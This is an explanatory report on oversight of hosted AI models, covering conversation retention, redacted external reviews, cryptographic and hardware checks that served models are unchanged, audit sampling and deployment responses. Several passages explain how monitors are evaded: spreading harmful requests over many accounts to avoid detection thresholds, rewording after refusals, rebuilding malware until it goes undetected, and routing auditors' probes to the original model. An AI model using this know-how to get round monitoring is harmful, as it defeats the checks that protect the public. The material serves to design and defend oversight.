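Conversations are the best evidence of misuse on a hosted model, but many business customers don't want the provider to keep them. A hospital or law firm may ask for zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store requests and answers. Probes and classifiers can still check each request while the model processes it. But if the provider later learns of a new jailbreak, it can only block future uses, because it has no stored conversations to check for people who already got dangerous help.

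The provider could store a count of flags for each account without keeping the text. But most accounts identified this way are harmless, and staff can't tell which ones are dangerous without the text. Keeping only flagged conversations doesn't solve this either. If someone splits a project into 50 fragments and each has a 2% chance of being flagged, the provider will keep an average of one fragment, which is probably too little to work out what the project was for.

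Another option is to summarise groups of similar conversations. Anthropic introduced a system for this, Clio, in 2024. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The system groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups with too few users and checks the descriptions for remaining private details. Staff can see that many people are asking about a subject without reading anyone's conversation. This can reveal a new kind of misuse that existing classifiers don't cover, but the minimum group size hides a single person doing something unusual.

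Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much one person's data can affect a published result, makes this tradeoff exact. For any result S, and for two sets of records that differ by one user,

Pr(S with the user) ≤ e^ε × Pr(S without the user)

The provider chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. Suppose ε is 1, and an alarm based on the published results has a 1% chance of going off when there is no attacker. Adding an attacker with one account can raise that chance to 2.7% at most, so the guarantee protects that attacker as well as it protects everyone else. It protects someone with many accounts much less, because the limit grows with each account. With five accounts, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer restricts the chance of detection. In 2025, Google researchers built Urania, a system that applies differential privacy to summaries of chatbot use.

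The case for not storing conversations is strong. If one conversation in a million is harmful, nearly all stored conversations belong to people who have done nothing wrong, and they may include diagnoses, confessions and business plans. Once a record exists, the provider can't fully control who will read it. Hackers can steal it, employees can misuse it, and a future government can demand it for purposes the users never agreed to. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would normally have deleted, as possible evidence in The New York Times's copyright case against it. A promise to delete data later therefore protects users less than not storing it. People who think someone might read their questions may also avoid asking about addiction or political dissent. A careful attacker can avoid being recorded by switching to an open-weight model, while the provider still stores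 everyone else's conversations.

One reason to keep transcripts is that some misuse is discovered only afterwards. Anthropic could investigate the eleven-month gap in its bioweapon classifiers only because it still had the contractors' transcripts. If it had deleted them, nobody could have found out whether a contractor had obtained dangerous help.

This argument supports storing some conversations briefly, but it is a poor reason to keep everyone's for years. Even Anthropic's 30-day rule did not last long. One compromise is to search conversations automatically without letting staff read them, as OpenAI is testing. Providers could also let customers choose between short-term storage and stricter limits on sensitive subjects, since a customer who never asks about virology loses nothing by accepting limits on it.

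### Company secrets

A company guards its weights most closely, but a reviewer needs access to them to run a relearning test. The company can run the reviewer's test on its own computers, so that the reviewer sees the results without holding a copy of the weights.

A capability is usually much harder to restore after filtering than after unlearning, even when the test scores are the same. A reviewer therefore has to know which method the developer used, but usually doesn't need the exact recipe.

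Customer lists are commercially sensitive too, but they show who has special access. Anthropic exempts some vetted users from its bioweapon classifiers. It could tell the public how many users are exempt and what kinds of organisation they work for. A reviewer checking the vetting would need to see some of the names and the reasons for approving them.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic fears that the architecture, meaning the design of the neural network, could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent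 chez Anthropic*. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. For monitoring deployed models, the restriction on customer data matters most, because a banned user who returns, or a project split over several accounts, may leave traces only in that data.

Companies also limit what reviewers can publish. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says it does this because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. But a person familiar with past reviews told Reuters that the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and relevant to the risk.

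Four arrangements from 2026 differ in how much readers can learn about what is missing. METR carried out the OpenAI review with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the terms of that review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives the terms of the November review.

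| Arrangement | What the reviewers could see | The company's control | What readers can learn about cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, July to August | Internal code, documents and some staff | The public got a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | Nothing, because the reviewers could not independently disclose redactions |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication | Anthropic made no redactions |
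| Review of Anthropic's assessment of automated research, November | The internal report and extensive private data | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Whether Anthropic made cuts, and whether findings depended on them |
| METR's employee-level access to Anthropic, from October | Most of what Anthropic's risk staff see | No veto, but Anthropic can redact narrow, predefined categories | METR can publicly dispute a cut without revealing its content |

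OpenAI received a 61-page report from its reviewers, so the public summary may leave out a great deal. Letting reviewers describe what was redacted places little burden on a company and helps readers considerably. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. Readers can't check that statement, but they know what METR is vouching for.

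Even so, describing a redaction doesn't replace the missing evidence. For the November review, METR told readers that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up.

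A public statement can also be accurate and still leave out something important. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A provider could create the same false comfort about dangerous capabilities by saying that a model is below its alarm threshold without saying how close it is.

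### How the detection works

Publishing a detection rule can make it much less effective. Suppose a developer investigates any account that gets two flags. Someone who sends 50 harmful fragments from one account, each with a 2% chance of a flag, has a 26% chance of triggering an investigation. If that person knows the rule and divides the fragments equally among five accounts, the chance falls to about 8%. With 25 accounts, it is about 1%.

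Hiding the rule helps less when attackers can see the outcome. Anthropic describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The agents only needed to know whether each product detected the malware, not how the product worked. Someone can attack a classifier in the same way if it refuses requests immediately, because they can reword the request after each refusal. Silently flagging the request for later investigation reveals less, but the user still gets the answer.

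A provider that hides everything asks the public to trust it completely. Publishing error rates, the share of traffic checked and the periods when a safeguard was off gives attackers little help. An attacker who knows that a filter misses 5% of harmful conversations still doesn't know how to write one that it will miss. The exact thresholds, the trained classifiers and examples of successful evasion would be much more useful to them.

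Anthropic has published the general design of its latest classifiers. The table of contents of its August risk report also lists an appendix on how it monitors internal use of its models, with a section on important limitations. In the February report, however, one appendix is titled only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can't tell what it covered.

Examples of attacks that a monitor missed are the hardest material to handle, because they are good evidence of its weakness but also show how to repeat the attacks. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work with METR, had access to examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. The examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the risk of catastrophe was probably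 low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Their review covered models that act against their developer's wishes rather than customers who misuse them, but a provider would face the same problem in disclosing how customers had evaded its classifiers.

In their warning, the reviewers told the public which way the missing evidence pointed without telling attackers what to do. But the arrangement was fragile because Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Jurkovic and colleagues also relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could not independently check whether the examples were typical.

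How much a company should disclose also depends on the subject. Anthropic's September account of misuse names the malware in some of its hacking cases and gives the online aliases of several operators, which other companies can use to search their own systems. In the biological cases, it omits the researchers' identities and some details of the agents they were studying. Few readers could use those details to prevent harm, but without them, outside biologists can't judge whether Anthropic was right to be concerned.

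### Who could be told what

The table suggests a division based on what each group could do with the information.

| Information | The public | Auditors | Governments | Rival companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tests | Subjects covered, scores and margins of error | Proxy or hashed tests, and full questions for vetted specialists | Full questions, in classified settings where necessary | Proxy or hashed tests |
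| Users' conversations | Totals and group summaries | Summaries, with selected conversations under strict rules | Specific records when the law requires them or serious harm is likely | None |
| Weights and training | Which kinds of safeguard the developer used | Tests on the company's computers and relevant training details | The same, for officials with a testing role | None |
| Customer lists | Numbers and types of customers with special access | A sample of names and the reasons for approval | Names relevant to an investigation | Signs that link fraudulent accounts |
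| Detection methods | Error rates, coverage and repaired gaps | Thresholds, missed attacks and unrepaired gaps | Gaps that create an urgent public danger | Attack techniques likely to work on their models too |

Governments are the most difficult case because they may be the only ones with the expertise to test a model's nuclear knowledge or the power to stop someone who is building a weapon, but they can also use conversation records to find their critics. They should therefore have to ask for particular records instead of receiving all of them. Auditors, who don't have a government's power over users, can do much of the routine checking, provided they can tell the public when a company refuses them something important.

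Rival companies need warnings more than evidence. In the chikungunya case, a warning about the rerouted requests could have helped the other company protect itself, even if it left out the scientists' names and the text of their conversations. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already share information about distillation attempts, so they could use similar channels for these warnings.

A gap that is dangerous to reveal while it is open is much safer to reveal once it is fixed. The gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers ended in April 2026, but the company did not disclose it until 14 August, according to The Next Web. Anthropic could have told an auditor as soon as it found the gap, and the auditor could have checked the repair before the public disclosure.

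## How outsiders can verify the claims

An auditor who has tested a model still has to rely on the provider's word once customers start using it. Four claims matter most for reacquisition: customers get the model the auditor tested, nobody has retrained it since, the monitoring runs and works, and no hidden copy or secret training run exists. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a provider could prove that every answer came from the tested model even while its classifiers were off. Anthropic's classifiers were off on its contractors' platforms for eleven months.

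| Claim | Main methods | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Customers get the tested model | Comparing answers, attestation, recomputing answers, cryptographic proofs | Answers that nobody checks |
| Nobody has retrained it | Tracking changes in answers, comparing hashes of the weights, re-running parts of the training | A retrained copy on other computers |
| The monitoring runs and works | Planted test requests, access to classifiers and logs | Traffic that never reaches the monitor |
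| No hidden copy or training run exists | Counting chips, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers | Small runs on a few chips |

### Comparing a service's answers

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore answer the same prompt differently each time, and an outsider has to compare collections of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built a test that does this with about ten answers per prompt. It compares the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token, and the test calculates

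difference = (average similarity within the service's answers) + (average similarity within the copy's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If the same model wrote both sets, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. The test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of changes. In summer 2024, it found that 11 of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models gave different answers from the weights Meta had released.

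The test is less reliable for small changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test's power to detect compression of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%. Two honest services can also fail the test if they run the same weights with different software. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that hidden instructions from the provider cause false accusations too, and proposes comparing the tools a model chooses instead of the text it writes. That method detected substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested.

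An auditor can avoid some of these false alarms by comparing a service with its own past answers. This also works for closed models if the auditor records a baseline during the original evaluation. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent services the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing. Their method scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146. However, only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, return these probabilities.

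*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the first token of each answer. The researchers set the service to always give its most likely token and searched for prompts where two tokens were almost exactly tied. Tiny numerical differences decide a tie, so an unchanged model keeps switching between the two tokens. A small change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

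Suppose a tester has five such prompts and sends each one three times. If the model is unchanged and both tokens are equally likely, the chance of getting three identical answers to one prompt is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. The chance of getting identical answers on all five prompts is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, so that result would be strong evidence of a change. With five prompts and three answers to each, the method detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. The researchers then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, a public notice explained that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger model.

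Relearning can take as few as 16 steps, so these tests may be sensitive enough to detect it. But they are poor at detecting LoRA, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights. They also can't distinguish changes caused by a restored capability from those caused by a new graphics chip. A detected change therefore justifies repeating the capability tests but isn't evidence of danger.

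A dishonest provider could also recognise the auditor's strange one-letter prompts and send them to the original model. An auditor can make this harder by sending ordinary-looking prompts from several accounts, but this costs more.

### Attestation by secure hardware

With attestation, outsiders trust the company that made the chips instead of the provider. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works. When a server starts, its processor creates a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor measures the software loaded there and signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The graphics chip produces its own signed report and releases the keys for encrypted communication only after both reports pass the checks.

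An outsider can compare the measurement with the one recorded during the evaluation. The measurement covers only the software, so the software also has to calculate a hash of the model's weights and refuse to load any weights other than those evaluated. If the software also sends every request through a classifier, a matching measurement is evidence that the monitoring runs, but it doesn't show how well the classifier works.

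Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation depends on the manufacturer's keys and software, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side effects such as timing. Attestation is also unavailable on some of the specialised AI chips that Google and Amazon make. A provider can also run the approved model on attested servers and another model elsewhere. To guard against this, each customer's software would have to demand a valid attestation report before sending a request.

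### Recomputing logged answers

An auditor who has the weights, the prompt and the answer can run the model again and compare the results, but honest runs often give different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, for example, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. The order inside a graphics chip depends partly on how many other requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking its most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

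Their method accepts small differences and measures how large they are. The provider logs the prompt, the answer and the seed, a number that fixes all the random choices. The auditor feeds the whole text through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which typically processes tokens three to five times faster than writing them. At each position, the auditor calculates which token the model should have chosen with that seed and compares it with the token in the log:

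gap = (ℓ_a + T × g_a) − (ℓ_p + T × g_p)

Here ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the random number that the seed assigns to it, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The auditor's token is marked a and the provider's is marked p. When the tokens match, the gap is zero. Rounding usually causes a mismatch only when two tokens were nearly tied, so the gap is small. The auditor limits the effect of extreme values, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of runs known to be honest.

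Over 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The method detected compression to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens of output, counting only false-positive rates up to 1%. Detecting a subtler change, compression of the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model with 30 billion weights, the method failed to detect the smallest changes when honest runs came from different kinds of chip, but detected them when the auditor and provider used the same equipment.

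Activations provide more information per token. TOPLOC, an earlier method that Karvonen and colleagues used for comparison, saves the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer so that an auditor can recompute them. Their own method saves a compressed summary of the activations. It detected 4-bit compression from two tokens. In the hardest comparison, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 32.

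Matching activations only show that the approved model could have processed the text. A provider could generate an answer with a retrained model, then run the approved model over it and save those activations. Checking the tokens against the seed detects this, because the approved model would usually have produced different tokens with that seed.

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) offers another partial defence. The provider must publish a hash of its internal record before it learns which parts the auditor will inspect. This adds at most 2.1% to the computation. A cheating provider can still pass by running the approved model alongside the other one. Having to run both removes the incentive to cheat for a company trying to save money, but a company hiding a dangerous model might be willing to pay for both.

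Karvonen and colleagues tested compression, wrong settings and software errors, not fine-tuned models. A model that has relearned virology may differ most from the original when someone asks about virology, so an auditor should include answers to such questions in the sample. The auditor also needs the weights, and usually the seeds and any hidden instructions, which for a closed model means working on the provider's computers.

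### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of hash that ties the provider to one set of weights. The auditor tests the model that has those weights. Later, the provider attaches a proof to an answer, and anyone can check that the committed weights produced that answer.

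Checking takes much less computation than repeating the calculation because the proof turns the calculation into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the checker picks a point at random from p possibilities, a false polynomial passes with probability at most d/p. With p around 2¹²⁴, as in one of the newest systems, a provider has practically no chance of getting a false polynomial accepted by luck.

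Until recently these proofs were far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic developed one, FlashProve, with academic and industry partners, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its costs. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes the other.

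| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion active per token | 32 billion weights |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | 41 to 50 times as long |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 21 seconds on one processor thread | 19 seconds on one processor core |
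| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Random choice of tokens | Not covered | Covered |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two cost figures use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. Sable's proofs cost 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, or about $16 per million. These proofs leak information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. FlashProve avoids this leak, but by default each of its proofs covers only one token of the answer.

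Both systems also prove computations by a version of the model that uses whole numbers, which isn't quite the model companies normally run. Sable's version of one model had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version, and the auditor would have to test that version too. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that the time FlashProve takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights.

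Methods that require less computation prove less. Song's system works with a model's normal arithmetic and checks random samples of the calculation. At its default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks only selected paths through the network. This takes the provider milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an earlier full proof, but the checker receives some of the weights, which the owner of a closed model may not accept.

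Proving every answer is still too expensive for a large service, but proving a random sample may not be. At 72 times the normal cost, proofs for 1% of the traffic would add 72% to the provider's computing bill, and proofs for 0.1% would add about 7%. The provider must not know which answers it will have to prove until it has sent them.

### Proofs about training

Any retraining changes the weights and therefore their hash. If attestation or a cryptographic proof ties today's answers to the hash recorded at the evaluation, an auditor can confirm that the model behind those answers hasn't changed without knowing anything about its training. This is the most practical way to check that nobody has retrained the served model.

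An auditor needs training records to check a developer's claim that it filtered hazardous text out of the original data. The developer can save copies of the weights at regular intervals, along with hashes of the data used in each interval. The auditor then picks an interval, repeats the training from the copy saved at its start, and checks that the result matches the next copy, allowing for rounding. The auditor can also search the data for hazardous text. The records have to cover all of training, from the random starting weights to the hash of the released model, or the developer could train on other data during a gap.

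Cryptography could let a developer prove how it trained a model without showing the data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a zero-knowledge proof of training. On a challenge of 512 tokens, the proof took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 550 billion tokens, about a billion times the length of that challenge. At this speed, a developer could prove only a tiny part of such a run.

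### How many actions to check

When checking everything costs too much, an auditor can check a random sample. If the auditor checks a share f of all actions and n of them are violations, each violation escapes with a probability of 1 − f. All of them escape with a probability of (1 − f)ⁿ, so

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 1% and n at 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

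| Violations | 0.1% checked | 1% checked | 10% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 41% |
| 30 | 3% | 26% | 96% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The chance of catching a violation depends on the number of violations and the share of actions checked, not on the total number of actions. A small sample works well against a provider that secretly serves another model to everyone, because every answer is a violation. It works badly against relearning, because one training run may be enough to restore a capability. If an auditor checks a random 1% of training runs, there is a 95% chance of missing all five runs that restore a capability. To catch at least one of the five with 95% probability, the auditor would have to check 45% of all training runs. It makes more sense to sample answers but check every change to the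 weights.

A relearning run that initially goes undetected may still be discovered later. If the log contains 300 of the retrained model's answers, a 1% sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. But the auditor also has to recognise the violation. If each check does so only half the time, the sampling rate f is effectively 0.5%, and the chance of detection falls to 78%.

The formula also assumes that every violation is in the log. If a provider leaves out 270 of the 300 violations, the chance of catching one drops from 95% to 26%, and if it leaves out all of them, even checking the entire log won't help. Completeness therefore matters at least as much as sample size. To check for omissions, the auditor can compare the number of tokens in the log with customers' bills and the hours the chips were running. The provider could also give customers a hash of each answer as a receipt, so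 they can later check whether it is in the log.

The provider should publish a hash of the whole log before the auditor chooses entries at random to check. Otherwise, the provider could rewrite the entries it knows the auditor will check.

### Whether the monitoring works

Attestation can show that a classifier is running, and logs can show that it produced scores. To test whether it catches harmful requests, an auditor can plant some among ordinary traffic. The auditor writes the requests, gives the provider a hash of the list and sends them from accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts. The provider then hands over its record of flags, and the auditor reveals the list and counts how many of the planted requests were flagged. This also tests monitors that flag conversations silently, which outsiders can't otherwise observe.

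If the monitor catches all 300 planted requests, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of requests of that kind. The result doesn't extend to other kinds, such as a project split over dozens of sessions, so the auditor has to plant those too. The auditor should also send requests through every route into the model, including staff tools and cloud partners.

Planted requests measure how often the monitor misses harm, but not how often it flags harmless users. To measure that, the auditor needs a sample of real flags, which again raises the problem of customers' privacy.

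### What access evaluators get and need

Many of these checks depend on access that outside evaluators rarely have. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what they learn about it and how much time they have. It then defines three levels of access.

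| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use | What it allows for reacquisition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Sending prompts and reading answers | A list of safeguards and brief statements about internal tests | Minor updates and low-risk models | Tests of skill and refusals |
| AL2 | Also token probabilities, fine-tuning and classifier responses | Also the safeguards' thresholds and error rates | Large increases in capability | Relearning runs and sensitive tracking of changes |
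| AL3 | Also full activations, custom training methods and the classifiers themselves | Full internal reports and records of attacks | Step changes in capability, or when the release depends on the result | Tampering with the weights or activations, and separate tests of each classifier |

When the paper appeared in January 2026, most evaluators could only send prompts and read answers. They also had little time. The EU code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time an evaluator can run existing tests but can seldom build new ones or repeat those that fail. METR has much deeper, employee-level access at Anthropic, though it excludes customer data.

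Prompts alone don't reveal how easily an unlearned model would regain its hazardous knowledge, so the suggestion to use AL1 for minor updates makes sense for general capability but is a poor fit for reacquisition. For any model that relies on unlearning, outsiders should at least be able to fine-tune a copy, however small the update.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that deeper access has risks. For example, token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Companies can reduce these risks by giving evaluators time-limited accounts and logging their activity. Giving evaluators more time also has a drawback, because the model may change considerably between their first test and the release. A long evaluation therefore needs a final check that the released weights are the ones the evaluators tested.

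### Verification between states

A company cannot prove from its own records that it has no hidden copy of a model or secret training run, because it could leave either out of them. Outsiders have to look instead for the physical resources these would need, mainly chips. Two studies of international agreements examine how this could work when a government may be trying to cheat.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge what states could verify today and after five years of serious effort.

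| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of risks, or supply chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The entry on regulating data centres is the one that matters for detecting whether models have regained dangerous capabilities. One scheme requires special verification hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust, where they can check computations without exposing secrets. Neither exists at the necessary scale, so the "yes" for this entry depends on governments paying to build them well before they need the results.

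Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, start with what inspectors could do immediately, which is to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Interviews and whistleblower protection also need no new technology, and could reveal a secret project that left no trace in the declared data centres. All of this requires governments to let foreign inspectors in, and Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support.

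Other mechanisms need development. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. But anyone who extracts the chip's secret key could answer from somewhere else. Most of the mechanisms Scher and Thiergart describe need years of research, but they think one type of tamper-resistant processor, which would sit beside existing chips and check their work, could be ready for installation in less than two years.

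Inspectors also have to find out what the chips are doing. A data centre could declare all its work, and inspectors could repeat a random part of it in the jointly trusted data centre. The operator would then have to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Another option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For instance, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow link to the outside, which would be fast enough to send text answers but too slow for the group to join a larger training run.

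These methods suit large training runs. Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training, partly because the size of a run sometimes serves as a rough measure of a model's risk. They already see training spread over many sites as a serious problem, since sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could be used together. Harack and colleagues also assume that inspectors will have to cover small data centres.

Fine-tuning to restore a capability uses far less computing than anything these schemes are meant to detect. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. The 300-million-token run that O'Brien and colleagues used on a filtered model with 6.9 billion weights therefore took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly nine hours on one modern data-centre chip. That is 0.02% of the 45,000 chip-hours available in the same nine hours at a site with 5,000 chips. An inspector who could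 account for 99.9% of the site's work could still miss it. Limiting connections between chips wouldn't help either, because the run needs only one. Undoing unlearning takes even less computing, and abliteration requires no training.

For closed models, the best available option is to control the weights instead of the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep the weights inside one data centre, which inspectors then watch closely. Anyone who wanted to retrain the model would have to do it there or steal the weights first. For open-weight models, this option ends at release, because anyone with a copy and a single suitable chip can then retrain them in an office or at home. An agreement that covers those models would have to apply before the developer publishes them.

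## Responding to a detection and deterring the next attempt

Detection and verification reduce risk only if someone acts on the results. For a hosted model, that is usually the provider, whose options range from withholding one answer to taking the model offline.

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out the framework that later work on these responses builds on. It adapts the framework from computer security, where teams plan in advance how to handle a break-in. The company prepares, monitors, restricts access when something goes wrong, and then repairs the model and restores service. It can restrict particular users, the number of requests, the model's features, its permitted uses or the whole model. The framework does not cover open-weight models. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that the restrictions depend on continuous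 logging and on thresholds the company sets beforehand.

The table lists the main responses from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What it stops | What it costs honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Block the request | One answer | A researcher with a legitimate question has to reword it or look elsewhere |
| Move the user to a weaker model | The most capable help | Worse answers |
| Demand identification | Anonymous use of the account | Delay, lost privacy, and exclusion of people without the right documents |
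| Ban the account | All use through that account | Lost access for everyone who shares the account |
| Report to authorities or other companies | Possibly the project itself, or its move to another service | An investigation that the provider can't call off |
| Roll back or withdraw the model | Use by everybody | Broken products, and danger where emergency services rely on the model |

More severe responses need stronger evidence. In the earlier example of a million accounts, investigating any account with two flags picked out about 1,200 harmless ones. Moving these users to a weaker model for a day would annoy them, but banning them would cut off harmless customers, and reporting them would give the authorities the names of innocent people. A person should therefore approve bans and reports. Software can reasonably block requests by itself, and has to, because a dangerous answer can't be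 recalled once the user has read it.

An identity check doesn't guarantee that the person using a verified session is the person who passed the check. Anthropic describes a criminal who sent victims to a fake verification page that passed their details on to a real service. The victims completed a genuine identity check, and the criminal took over the verified session.

A ban stops future help but can't undo help already given. By the time Anthropic banned the group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets, the group had already built a set of simulation tools that worked without Claude. Reporting the group to the authorities may still be useful, since they can act on the project itself. Warning other companies helps when a banned user is likely to try another model. After the chikungunya investigation, Anthropic shared its findings with the affected AI companies and governments.

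Withdrawing a model hurts honest users most, and the harm grows as more of them come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had built anything on either. O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommend agreeing on fallbacks with safety-critical customers in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The provider can also keep a list of customers who retain access during a withdrawal. If it has no way to separate users, everyone loses access, as happened with Fable and Mythos in June 2026.

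Attackers could break into the accounts of exempt customers and continue from there. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company withdraws its model completely for this reason.

Someone also needs the authority to act on a detection. At Toyota, any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it, and the paper suggests that AI companies consider sharing the power to restrict a model similarly. Sharing this power would make it harder for one executive to ignore a warning for commercial reasons, but it would also lead to more unnecessary interruptions.

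### When an attempt stops paying

The prospect of a response can also discourage people from trying. Suppose someone gains B from misusing a model if nobody detects it, and loses L if the provider does. If the chance of detection is p, the attempt is worth, on average,

(1 − p) × B − p × L

The attempt doesn't pay when this is negative, which happens when

p > B / (B + L)

The table uses invented values, because nobody has measured B or L for real misusers.

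| Benefit if undetected (B) | Loss if detected (L) | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 10 | 90 | 10% |

Almost no monitor is good enough to deter a user who would lose only a disposable account (near the top of the table), but even a poor one may deter a scientist who could lose a career (near the bottom).

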